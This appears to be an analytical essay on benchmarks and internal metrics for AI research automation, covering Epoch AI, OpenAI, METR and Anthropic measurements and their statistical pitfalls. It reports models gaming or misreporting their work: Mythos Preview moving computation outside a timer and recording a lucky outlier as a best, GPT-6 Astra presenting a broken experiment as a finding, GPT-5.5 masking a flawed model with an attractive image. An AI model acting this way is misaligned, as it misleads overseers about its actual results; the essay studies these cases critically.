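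A second difficulty with the pull-request results is that o3-mini scored poorly for reasons that had little to do with research engineering. OpenAI suspected that the model followed instructions badly and was confused about the format for calling its tools. Its successors were better at both. Some of the rise from o3-mini to o3 therefore probably came from fixing these problems, which had hidden what o3-mini could do. Fixing them makes the models more useful, but it can happen only once, so this part of the rise is a poor basis for extrapolation.

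The grading change does not affect the five-point gap between o3 and o4-mini, because OpenAI tested both models after the correction. The gap could still be due to chance if the set has too few tasks. If the two models' results had a correlation of 0.5, the set would need about 370 tasks for a five-point gap to exceed the margin of error. OpenAI's error bars cannot rule out chance, because the company computed them by resampling the attempts at each task while treating the tasks as fixed. It acknowledged that this can make the intervals too narrow on small sets.

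PaperBench, another test in the same card, ranked the two models in the opposite order. It requires an agent to reproduce 20 published AI research papers from scratch, and divides the work into 8,316 separately graded parts. o4-mini scored 24% and o3 scored 18%. Both tests are supposed to measure progress towards automated research, so a lab that looked at only one could be wrong about which model was closer.

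Passing the hidden tests is also a lower standard than satisfying a colleague. The project maintainers in METR's study would have rejected roughly half of the test-passing fixes. If OpenAI's engineers were as strict, they would have accepted o3's work on about 22% of the pull requests. Consistent with this, OpenAI's overall judgment in April 2025 was that the models were competent at well-specified coding but performed poorly on more realistic and open-ended work, and that they did not reach the High level.

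### Epoch AI's test of its own jobs

Epoch AI went further and graded models by the standard it applies to its staff. The idea started with the researcher Anson Ho, who in February 2026 gave AI systems several of his own tasks, such as rebuilding the web interface of an economic model and moving an article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and newsletter. A task counted as complete only if Ho would want to use the result in practice. The systems failed all of them. OpenAI's browsing agent moved some of the article's text but made a mess of the footnotes. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, Ho estimated a 10% chance that an AI could do that whole task by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by mid-2028.

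Epoch then expanded the exercise into a regular test. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first round, published in October 2026. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model got about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

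For each task, Epoch used a rubric listing the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. A model's score is the share of those requirements that its work met, and 100% means that Epoch could safely hand over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October round with averages of 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) caution in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to doing the job. The models may have met mostly the easier requirements, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

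A model can meet most of a task's requirements and still rarely meet all of them. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently with a probability of 65%. It would meet all ten about once in 75 attempts. At 82% it would do so about once in seven, and it would need about 93% to succeed half the time. Real requirements are not independent, because a model that misunderstands an assignment tends to fail several at once. But the example shows how a rubric score can rise a long way while the number of usable results stays near zero, and how that number could then climb quickly.

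Epoch repeated the test in November with six newer models. None met the employee standard on any task (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two Claude models reached the lower standard of a contractor when they analysed a data centre.

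The most striking result is the 17-point gap between two models that look equal on the index, but the test is small. If November's test had 11 tasks, as October's did, that gap would exceed the margin of error only if the task-by-task differences between the two models had a standard deviation below about 25 points. The differences could easily vary more than that, since rubric scores can run from 0 to 100. The result is good evidence that Fable 5.2 did better on Epoch's tasks, but weaker evidence about office work in general, because Epoch mostly does research and data analysis and is not a typical office.

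There are still good reasons to expect such gaps. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks tend to cover work that is easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train their models for the benchmarks. Two models can therefore match on the kinds of task an index includes and differ on the kinds it leaves out. In Epoch's October round, the models did better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment or picking up a style from examples. Models with downloadable weights struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

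The failures in that round looked much like those of a hasty junior researcher. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text to finish their work, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported this as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's house style and produced a chart with so much information that it was hard to read. A human designer given the same assignment made a simple one.

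According to Hong, models working on research tasks in November reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt, and struggled to pick out the key findings. Hidden tests like those for pull requests would miss most of these faults, because an experiment with a badly chosen setting still runs and a cluttered chart may contain all the right numbers.

The score of Anthropic's best model rose from 65% to 82% in the month between the two rounds, while that of OpenAI's stayed at 65%. These scores are comparable only if Epoch used the same tasks and rubrics both times and the graders were equally strict. After only a month, graders may also have remembered the October answers, and a grader who has just seen one kind of mistake may be quicker to spot it again.

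### Why people do the grading

Epoch's method is expensive because people have to grade each result. AI models could grade the results for much less, but the models in the November test preferred their own output to better work by humans.

The Remote Labor Index, a larger test of paid work, showed a similar problem. It consists of 240 freelance projects, worth $144,000 in total, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, compare each result with a professional's work. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the best model, Claude Fable 5, matched or beat the professional's work on 16.1% of the projects it attempted. When the benchmark launched about eight months earlier, the best agent managed 2.5%.

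The evaluators also tried using AI models as judges. The judges ranked the models in the right order but scored them far too high. Human evaluators gave 6.3% to GPT-5.5 and 8.3% to Claude Opus 4.8. The AI judges scored them almost three times and about two and a half times as high, or roughly 18% and 21%, which is above the best model's true score. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a building, but its actual 3D model was flawed. To catch this, a judge has to open the file in the right software and inspect it, which current agents do badly.

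A generous AI judge could still track progress if its generosity stayed constant. But these two ratios differ by about a fifth, and they may change further as models learn to produce work that looks better than it is. A lab that switches from human graders to an AI judge therefore needs to have both grade the same batch of work first, and to repeat the check with each new generation of models.

### Bias from removing tasks that a model can solve

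Organisations that build a hard test often start with more tasks than they need and discard those a current model can already solve. This leaves more room for scores to improve, but it also makes the test harder for that model than for others. OpenAI acknowledged that FrontierScience, its set of difficult science problems, was somewhat biased against its own models because the company had discarded tasks they got right.

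Suppose two equally able models each solve 50 of 100 candidate tasks. Both solve 35 of the tasks, each solves 15 that the other cannot, and neither solves the remaining 35. If a lab discards every task that the first model solved, that model scores 0% on the remaining 50, while the second scores 30%. If the lab discards only a random half of the first model's successes, the gap would be smaller, with the two models scoring about 33% and 43% on the remaining 75 tasks.

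OpenAI's safety tests include an extreme case of this bias. OpenAI built one test set from the hardest conversations that testers had found while trying to make o3-mini produce harmful content. When it later ran several models on this set, o3-mini scored lowest. OpenAI said this was expected, because the testers had chosen conversations that o3-mini had failed on. The result was not evidence that the other models were safer in general.

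The bias also affects a company's later models. A new model usually shares some strengths and weaknesses with its predecessor, so the filtered test can make it look too weak beside a rival's model, though less so than the predecessor. The same test can make the company's progress look too fast, because some of the old model's failures were bad luck.

Epoch's test has a small amount of the same bias. Before publishing the October results, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates this step in its own work. If all tasks counted equally, restoring the chart task as a twelfth task with a score of 100% would raise Fable 5.1's average from 65% to about 68%. It would also break the tie with GPT-6 Astra unless that model did about as well on the task.

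Removing tasks as models solve them causes a more serious problem over time. If a harder task replaced each one that a model mastered, the model could improve with every version and still score 65%. The results would also omit the tasks that models have learned to do, which are the clearest evidence of automation. Epoch avoided this by announcing the removal and explaining why. A more complete solution would be to keep solved tasks as anchor tasks and report them separately, so that readers could see both the harder set and the growing list of work that models can take over.

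An organisation can avoid filtering tasks against a model by selecting them according to how much trouble they gave people. OpenAI did this with OpenAI-Proof Q&A, a set built from past bottlenecks in its own research. Because these problems were chosen for holding up researchers, not for defeating a particular model, the selection favours neither OpenAI's models nor its competitors'. But such problems are scarce, so the set will be small, and one extra success can move the score by several points.

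## Anthropic's repeated code-speedup test

One of Anthropic's tests measures how much faster a model can make a program run. The score has no fixed maximum, so the test is slow to saturate. Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small language model. The new model has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times a run and tries again. If a run took 60 minutes at the start and takes 20 at the end, the speedup is 3×.

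The code runs on an ordinary processor, without the specialised chips that labs use for large models. Anthropic averages the speedup over repeated attempts and compares it with the 4× speedup of an expert's solution. It estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4×.

Anthropic reported in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 averaged a 3.0× speedup, although its best attempts beat the expert. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that Sonnet 4.5 was the first model to average more than 4×. Claude Mythos Preview reached 52× in April 2026.

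| Solver | Speedup | Doublings of speed | Running time if the original code took 100 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert (4–8 hours) | 4× | 2.0 | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 3.0× | 1.6 | 33 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 2.5× | 1.3 | 40 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 5.5× | 2.5 | 18 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16.5× | 4.0 | 6.0 minutes |
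| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 34× | 5.1 | 2.9 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 52× | 5.7 | 1.9 minutes |

Anthropic's published scores contain two discrepancies. Anthropic later gave Opus 4's score as 2.8×. It also reported 16.53× for Claude Sonnet 4.6, exactly the figure for Opus 4.5, but described Sonnet 4.6 as the better of the two, so one of the numbers may be a copying error. Neither discrepancy matters much compared with a 17-fold rise.

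### How much better the models became

The ratio of 52 to 3 is about 17, which is 4.1 doublings in 11 months, or about one every 2.7 months. Logarithms suit this test because separate improvements multiply. If one change halves the running time and another halves it again, the code is four times as fast.

The scale also affects whether progress seems to be speeding up or slowing down. Between Opus 4 and Mythos Preview, successive records added 2.5, 11, 17.5 and 18 to the speedup multiple, which looks like acceleration followed by steady progress. The same steps were 0.9, 1.6, 1.0 and 0.6 doublings, so on that scale progress has slowed since Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 had already achieved nearly all of the possible saving in running time.

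Even on the logarithmic scale, equal steps may not be equally hard. Anthropic has a similar test in which models speed up a kernel, a small program that does the core calculations on a chip. Anthropic estimated that a person would need about one hour to reach a 4× speedup, eight hours for 200× and 40 hours for 300×. Going from 4× to 200× therefore takes a person about 1.2 hours per doubling. Going from 200× to 300× takes 32 more hours for little more than half a doubling, or about 55 hours per doubling.

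Anthropic gives only one human reference point for the training code. If every doubling of the speedup took as long as the first two, a person would need 11 to 23 hours to reach 52×. If later doublings became harder as quickly as they do in the kernel test, it could take weeks. Anthropic's claim that Claude is superhuman at this kind of work is plausible, but it compares Claude with a person who stops after a day at most. Letting several experts work for a week would be a better check.

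### Why the score lasts longer than a pass rate

If Anthropic had counted only whether each attempt reached a 4× speedup, Opus 4.5 would probably have passed nearly every time, since it averaged four times that mark. The test then could not have distinguished it from Mythos Preview. The company's 76% success rate on open-ended coding sessions has a similar limit, because it can rise by at most 24 percentage points.

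A pass rate can also stall well before it reaches 100%. Anthropic runs 45 of the longer SWE-bench Verified tasks on each model. Opus 4.5 solved 21 of them and Opus 4.6 averaged 21.2, even though Opus 4.6's speedup on the training code was twice as large. OpenAI found broken tasks when it audited the benchmark, and these may explain part of the stall.

One false result can ruin a score that has no maximum. If 29 attempts out of 30 had speedups of 50× and one had a false speedup of 5,000×, the average would be 215×. In a pass rate, one false success among 30 adds only 3.3 percentage points. In the training test, Anthropic caught Mythos Preview moving the real computation into a function that ran outside the timer, so that the timed part only had to look up the answer. Anthropic excluded the attempts in which it found cheating, and people checked all the top-scoring ones.

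Kernel scores are less steady than those for the training code because Anthropic reports the best attempt instead of the average. With the standard scaffold, Opus 4.5 reached 252×, the newer Opus 4.6 only 190×, and Mythos Preview 399×. An experimental scaffold raised Opus 4.6 to 427×, a larger gain than moving to the new-generation Mythos Preview with the standard scaffold.

Any speedup also has an upper limit, though nobody knows what it is, because a processor can do only so many calculations per second and training needs a certain number of them. If the original code used 1% of the processor's capacity, better use of the same hardware could make it at most 100 times as fast, so a model that had reached 52× could not double its speedup again this way. Going beyond 100× would require doing fewer calculations while still passing the correctness checks.

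The smaller gains since Opus 4.5 could be an early sign of such a ceiling, but a handful of models is too few to tell. Anthropic also has to keep the hardware the same. For example, if the original code used only one of the processor's cores, every model could achieve a larger speedup on a machine with more cores.

### What 52 times means for research

Anthropic warns against reading the result as a speedup of real training, because it depends on how much room for improvement the original code left. Code that a lab's engineers have spent months tuning leaves much less room. The company considers comparing models with each other, or with a person on the same task, more informative than the speedup multiple.

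Even if Claude could make all of a lab's experiments 52 times as fast, research would speed up much less because the rest of the work would take as long as before. This limit is known as Amdahl's law. Suppose running experiments takes 30% of a project's time. Making them three times as fast would make the whole project 1.25 times as fast, and making them 52 times as fast would make it only 1.42 times as fast. Researchers might use the faster code to run more experiments instead, but they would still have to decide which ones were worth running and what the results meant.

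In a March 2026 poll of 130 people in Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. It also thinks that doubling the pace of AI progress would take far more than doubling each person's productivity, because extra research effort brings diminishing returns.

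### Pass marks as evidence of safety

Anthropic used the speedup test mainly to check whether a model was becoming dangerous. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, had a threshold for models that could fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. If a model crossed that threshold, Anthropic had to protect it from theft and show that the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals.

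The training code and the kernel are two of six tasks in Anthropic's first internal research suite. The others include forecasting a time series and writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language. A second suite contains scaled-down versions of projects Anthropic's researchers have worked on.

| Test | Pass mark | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
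| Training code, average speedup | 4× | 3.0× | 16.5× | 52× |
| Kernel, best speedup | 100× | 49× | 252× | 399× |
| Forecasting error (lower is better) | 5.3 | 6.15 | 5.71 | 4.55 |
| Compiler, harder tests passed | 90% | 9% | 69% | 77% |
| Second suite, weighted score | 0.6 | 0.355 | 0.604 | 0.65 |

Anthropic chose the pass marks so that failing would be strong evidence of safety. An entry-level researcher should be able to do most of these tasks, so a model that cannot do them cannot replace one. Passing is much weaker evidence that a model could replace one, because the tasks take hours or days while the job involves projects that last weeks. Opus 4 missed all five marks in the table, and Anthropic concluded that it was below the threshold.

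This reasoning assumes that a model fails because it lacks the ability. On the second suite, Opus 4 scored lower than its predecessor Sonnet 3.7, which got 0.440. Anthropic suspected this was partly because it had written the prompts to suit the older model. A poor setup can make a model look safer than it is.

The marks lasted about six months, until Opus 4.5 passed three of the five in November 2025. It passed the second suite's mark by only 0.004. Anthropic said it could no longer tell from the tasks alone whether a model had crossed the threshold. It also promised a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Such a report was the main extra safeguard the threshold required, so crossing the threshold would now change less.

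### Surveys and judgment

Anthropic then relied more on surveying its staff. For Opus 4.5, it surveyed 18 employees, most of them among the company's heaviest users of its coding tool. None believed the model could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job. Their median estimate was that it doubled their productivity.

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked 16 people, including some who used the tool less, whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months if the company improved its tools. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought the model could already do it. When Anthropic contacted the five who had answered positively, each of them either had been thinking of a different or easier standard or became more pessimistic on reflection, so the company reported the result as 0 of 16.

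Anthropic had good reason to check the five "yes" answers, because some of those respondents had given other answers that didn't fit with a "yes". But it described no similar check on the eleven who had said "no", and checking only the positive answers can only lower the count. The sample is also small. By the 95% Wilson interval, five positive answers out of 16 are compatible with 14% to 56% of staff holding that view, and none out of 16 with up to 19%. Anthropic called its case for Opus 4.6 more tenuous than for any earlier model.

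By April 2026, Anthropic had changed the threshold. A model now crosses it if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it can dramatically accelerate AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic still published Mythos Preview's task scores to compare it with earlier models, but no longer used them to decide whether the model had crossed the threshold. In a new survey of 18 staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic did not follow up on these answers.

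The company also began tracking whether its models' scores on a broad index of benchmarks were rising faster than before, a method it described as noisy and backward-looking. It placed Mythos Preview below the threshold mainly on the judgment of the official in charge of the policy. Staff had used the model extensively, and it did not seem close to replacing them.

One of the failures Anthropic listed in support came from a job much like the speedup test. After optimising a program, Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments, many on identical code, to get a lucky timing. It then recorded an outlier of 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although the typical time was about 7.58. A researcher with good judgment would have known that the program was no faster. The example is persuasive, but outsiders can't tell from a few selected failures how often the model works well.

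### METR's review

In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

Much of METR's criticism concerned the staff survey, which it thought provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options, and the framing of the questions. Its earlier research had also shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and in a survey of 16 people, a single answer is worth about six percentage points.

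METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. A staff survey about replacing researchers could miss such a speedup entirely.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but more evidence had emerged since the release of Opus 4.6. METR's own tests indicated that the model could not do the research in key fields, and there were no public reports of the model automating any of those fields. The lack of reports is weak evidence by itself, since a company that had automated its research might not announce it.

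METR recommended larger surveys with more neutral framing and finer answer options, as well as measures that would give earlier warning. Anthropic planned to revise its report, and METR published a second version of its review that accounted for the expected changes. In July 2026, Anthropic again judged that a new model, Claude Opus 5, was not close to replacing its researchers and had not crossed the threshold.

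## Anthropic's 50-point rise on open-ended coding sessions

The code-speedup test can be scored by timing the code, but much of the work inside an AI company can't be measured that way. For that work, Anthropic relies on records of its staff using Claude. Based on these records, its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports a 76% success rate on open-ended coding sessions in May. The rate had risen by 50 points in six months, which implies it was about 26% in November 2025.

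How much of that rise comes from a more capable Claude depends on how Anthropic scores the sessions and what else changed over those six months.

### How Anthropic scores a session

The sessions come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can read files, edit code and run commands. An engineer types a request, Claude works on it, and the engineer replies, often several times in a session. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) explains that Claude judges whether each internal session succeeded and sorts it into one of four classes of complexity. The June essay calls the classes trivial, routine, substantial and open-ended.

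Anthropic compares the range of tasks to how an engineer's assignments change with experience. A new engineer might fix a broken export button. A more experienced one might investigate why a network slows down under heavy load, and the most senior engineers decide what a team should build next.

The essay gives one example of an open-ended problem. A routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging flag that caused the crash. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, compared with the two to three days Anthropic would normally expect. Unlike the solutions to many open-ended problems, this fix was easy to check by seeing whether the jobs still crashed.

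A session that reaches its goal after even one correction doesn't count as a success, so the 26% success rate in November doesn't mean that Claude's work was useless in the other 74% of sessions.

It also means that the rate can rise a lot as corrections become less common. Suppose every session eventually reached its goal and corrections came at random. If engineers corrected Claude a fifth as often, with the average falling from 1.35 corrections per session to 0.27, the share of sessions with no corrections would rise 50 points, from 26% to 76%.

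The rule is also lenient because the judge sees only the session, so a session still counts as a success if an engineer finds a bug a week later. Such bugs are common enough to matter. When Anthropic ran an automated Claude reviewer over old code changes that its engineers had accepted, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

### What Anthropic has published

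The essay charts all four classes, but its text gives figures only for the open-ended one. Anthropic also says staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often for a year, including on the most complex tasks.

An earlier result extends the series back to the summer of 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's success rate on staff's most challenging tasks had doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The success rate was probably the same measure as in the rest of the series, since Anthropic used Claude to sort internal sessions into four classes for both publications, and two of the same people worked on the data. If the rate in December was still close to November's 26%, the rate in August was about 13%.

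The chart marks Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Mythos Preview appears twice, first when Anthropic's staff got access and again at its release. Anthropic's engineers therefore gained access to at least three new models between November and May. With releases this close together, almost any steady rise would coincide with some of them, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the models caused the rise.

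Chance can't explain a rise this large unless the samples were tiny. The essay doesn't give the number of sessions, but even with 30 open-ended sessions in each month, the margin of error on the difference would be about 22 points, and with 100 in each, it would be about 12. The true margins are somewhat wider, because sessions from the same engineer or project tend to resemble each other.

### Better models and better tools

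The code-speedup test shows that Claude improved over this period. METR's time horizons allow a rough estimate of how much of the rise better models could explain. On METR's curve for Opus 4.5, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. If the same slope applies to other Claude models, each doubling of the horizon raises the odds of success on a given task by about half.

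| Improvement in the 50% horizon | Doublings | Success rate it predicts, starting from 26% |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (5 hours 20 minutes) to Mythos Preview (16 hours) | 1.6 | 40% |
| Sonnet 4.5 (2 hours) to Mythos Preview (16 hours) | 3.0 | 55% |
| Sonnet 4.5 (2 hours) to the top of METR's interval for Mythos Preview (55 hours) | 4.8 | 71% |

Better models could therefore explain much, perhaps nearly all, of the rise. The estimate depends on the starting point, and staff probably used both older and newer models in November, when Opus 4.5 came out. The estimate is also crude because its slope comes from tasks that a program scored and the agent did without human help. A steeper slope on real work would close the remaining gap.

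The software around the models, Claude Code, also changed, and Anthropic says it improves daily. Anthropic found indirect evidence of changes beyond the models when it measured how long Claude works before stopping, across all users. The longest one in a thousand of these stretches grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January. The growth was smooth, although better models alone should have produced a jump at each release. Anthropic suggests that users were also coming to trust the tool, attempting more ambitious work and benefiting from improvements to the product.

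Anthropic could separate the effect of better models from that of better tools by running an old and a new model on the same problems, each with the old and the new version of Claude Code. The distinction hardly matters to an engineer who wants a problem solved, but one-off improvements to tools are a poor basis for a forecast.

### Better requests

Staff may also have learned to write better requests. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) provides a way to estimate how much this could contribute to the rise. It analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A Claude model rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale, using signs such as how precisely they worded their directions and what they asked Claude to verify.

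The study counted a session as a verified success only if a model judged it successful and there was hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved code changes that matched the request, or the user's explicit confirmation. Novices had verified successes in 15% of sessions, while users rated intermediate or higher had them in 28% to 33%. The study compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, subject and month, by users in the same broad occupational group.

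Even if every user had gone from novice to expert, the increase would have been from 15% to 33%, which in log-odds is less than half the rise from 26% to 76%. Anthropic's engineers were presumably not novices in November, and an increase from 28% to 33% is only about a tenth of that rise. The true effect of expertise may be even smaller, because the expertise rating also depended on whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly could make the user look less expert.

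This comparison measures only knowledge of the subject, but engineers may also have learned habits specific to Claude, such as telling it how to check its own work. Claude may also now do some of what skilled users used to do. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. A good question can clarify a vague request before anything goes wrong, and answering it presumably doesn't count as correcting Claude under Anthropic's rule.

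Anthropic could test whether better requests are the main cause of the rise by giving new models the exact requests that engineers wrote in November. If the success rate stayed high, the main cause would be something else.

### Different work under the same label

A change in the mix of tasks is harder to rule out. Even when sessions are sorted by difficulty, the mix can change within the open-ended class, because a problem can lack a clear specification and still be easy to solve. Anthropic notes under the chart that changes in workload can cause short-term fluctuations.

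Suppose the class contains easier problems, on which Claude succeeds 90% of the time, and harder ones, on which it succeeds 10% of the time. A 26% success rate means one problem in five is easier. For the rate to reach 76% without any improvement in Claude, more than four in five problems would have to be easier. A change that large within six months is unlikely, and engineers would probably notice it. A smaller shift could still add ten or twenty points to the success rate.

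Such a shift could happen without anyone choosing easier work. An engineer who trusts Claude may stop writing detailed instructions and just ask it to find out why something is slow. The same problem might then be classed as open-ended instead of substantial, because the request is vaguer. If the problems that move are easier than the average open-ended problem but harder than the average substantial one, the success rates of both classes rise.

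| Hypothetical sessions | Substantial | Open-ended | Both classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change in labels | 210 of 300 succeed (70%) | 26 of 100 succeed (26%) | 236 of 400 (59%) |
| After 100 sessions change class | 155 of 200 succeed (78%) | 81 of 200 succeed (41%) | 236 of 400 (59%) |

Here the open-ended rate rises by 15 points although no session's outcome changes. The combined rate stays at 59%, so publishing the number of sessions in each class would reveal the effect.

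Staff have also started doing work they would not have attempted without Claude. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of software error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. People choose projects like this partly because they expect Claude to succeed at them, which raises the success rate.

Data on outside users suggest the opposite shift. Anthropic found that the estimated value of the average session, based on what the work would cost on a freelance marketplace, rose 27% between October and April. The value rose about 43% for building new software and 32% for fixing software. Success rates also rose, both for software professionals and for everyone else. If more valuable tasks are usually harder, users were succeeding more often at harder work. However, the prices are a model's rough estimates,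 and a high price does not always mean a difficult task.

Anthropic's own staff may have behaved differently from these users. To find out, the company could mix open-ended sessions from November and May and ask engineers to rate each problem's difficulty without seeing the session's date or outcome.

### A change in the judge

The judge may have changed too. Anthropic doesn't say which Claude model it used, or whether the same version scored sessions from both months. A newer judge could be more lenient, or better at recognising success.

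A change in the judge could explain the whole rise only if the change were very large. If Claude's true success rate had stayed at 26%, a judge that made no mistakes in November would have had to pass about two thirds of the failures in May. A judge that was equally lenient in both months would not produce a rise by itself, and could hide part of one. Suppose that in both months it passed 95% of the real successes and 20% of the failures. The measured rates of 26% and 76% would then correspond to true rates of about 8% and 75%.

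A more plausible concern is that the same judge now overrates more of the work it grades. Newer models may write more convincing summaries of work with hidden flaws, and a Claude judge may be especially likely to accept another Claude model's explanations. AI judges in the Remote Labor Index similarly overrated flawed work.

The success rate can also rise without any improvement in Claude's work if engineers start accepting it without reading it closely, because fewer corrections then appear in the record the judge evaluates. Anthropic found that experienced outside users approved actions automatically in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users. But the experienced users also interrupted Claude more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. This suggests that they still monitor the work, although they check fewer individual steps.

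Anthropic has checked some of its other classifiers against independent records. In the study of outside users, more than 90% of the sessions that a model labelled as creating or changing code did contain code changes. This supports the labels for type of work, but it is much easier to tell whether code changed than whether the change was right. Anthropic also cautions that it couldn't see whether people later used the code or threw it away.

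The simplest check would be to have the current judge score the November sessions again. People could also grade a random sample from each month without seeing the dates. A third check would be to measure verified success, such as passing tests and accepted code changes, which depend less on a model's judgment.

Most of the rise is probably real, because no alternative explanation seems able to produce 50 points alone, and the models also improved substantially on fixed tests over the same months. But a somewhat easier mix of problems and a slightly more generous judge could together account for 10 or 20 points.

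### The next-step experiment

One of Anthropic's other experiments avoids several of these problems by giving every model the same decisions. Anthropic collected Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had investigated an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session, it found a moment when the researcher took the work off course for a while, which gave it 129 moments in total.

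Anthropic showed Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the suggestion or the researcher's actual choice was better. Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

Both models were given the same material, so easier problems or better requests can't explain this 13-point gain. The gain is also probably too large to be due to chance, since its margin of error would be about 12 points if the two models' results were unrelated and about 8.5 points if they had a correlation of 0.5.

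The 64% comes from moments that Anthropic chose because the researcher's decision had turned out badly, and the judge had this information. A model could therefore win by suggesting something different, even if the researcher's choice had been sensible given what anyone knew at the time. So the result doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers.

Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. So the judge didn't automatically prefer AI suggestions, but the result depends heavily on which moments Anthropic picks. If a quarter of a researcher's decisions were like those in the first set and the rest like those in the second, a model that won 64% of the time on the first set and 20% on the second would win 31% overall.

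Anthropic therefore uses the test to compare models with each other, with the human choice as a fixed reference point. The comparison may still be slightly unfair to Opus 4.5, which was one of the models available to researchers in early 2026 and may have suggested or gone along with some of the detours. If so, choosing moments because the work went wrong would select a disproportionate number of Opus 4.5's own mistakes and exaggerate a later model's gain.

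The experiment also provides little evidence about how well models choose which problem to investigate, since the researcher had already chosen it. Anthropic says Claude is still far behind skilled people at choosing goals. It describes the 13-point gain as an early signal that models are getting better at the judgment calls that research depends on, which is fair for a single test with 129 cases.

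### How use differs from a fixed test

The same model can look very different in real use and on a fixed set of tasks. In the fourth report of its Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) estimated the length of task at which Claude succeeded half the time. It used a random sample from November 2025, when most people were using Sonnet 4.5. The sample contained a million conversations from its chat service and a million records from its programming interface, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software.

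| Source of the tasks | Human time for a task at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds half the time |
|---|---|
| METR's fixed tasks | About 2 hours |
| Anthropic's programming interface | About 3.5 hours |
| Anthropic's chat service | About 19 hours |

Anthropic gives two main reasons for the difference. People can split a long task into smaller steps and correct Claude along the way, whereas METR's agents work alone. People also bring Claude tasks they expect it to do well. A lawyer who has seen Claude fail at one kind of contract will probably stop asking for it, so those failures disappear from the data.

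METR and Anthropic also made their estimates differently. METR timed people and scored attempts automatically. Anthropic had Claude estimate how long each task would take a person and judge whether its own work had succeeded. Anthropic then fitted a line to the average success rates for different types of task.

When the success rate falls slowly with task length, a small change in it can move the halfway point a long way. If the rate fell by five percentage points each time task length doubled, and users' help raised it by about 16 points at every length, the halfway point would move from 2 hours to 19. The ninefold gap could therefore arise without people making Claude nine times as capable.

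The index shows only a weak relation between difficulty and success. Claude succeeded at 66% of tasks that required a college degree and 70% of those that required less than a high school education. This may be partly because users choose their difficult requests carefully.

Anthropic's engineers make similar choices about which open-ended problems to give Claude. The 76% success rate is for the problems they chose, with an engineer available to answer questions, so it doesn't show how often Claude would succeed on all the company's open-ended problems or without help.

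### How much work Claude leads

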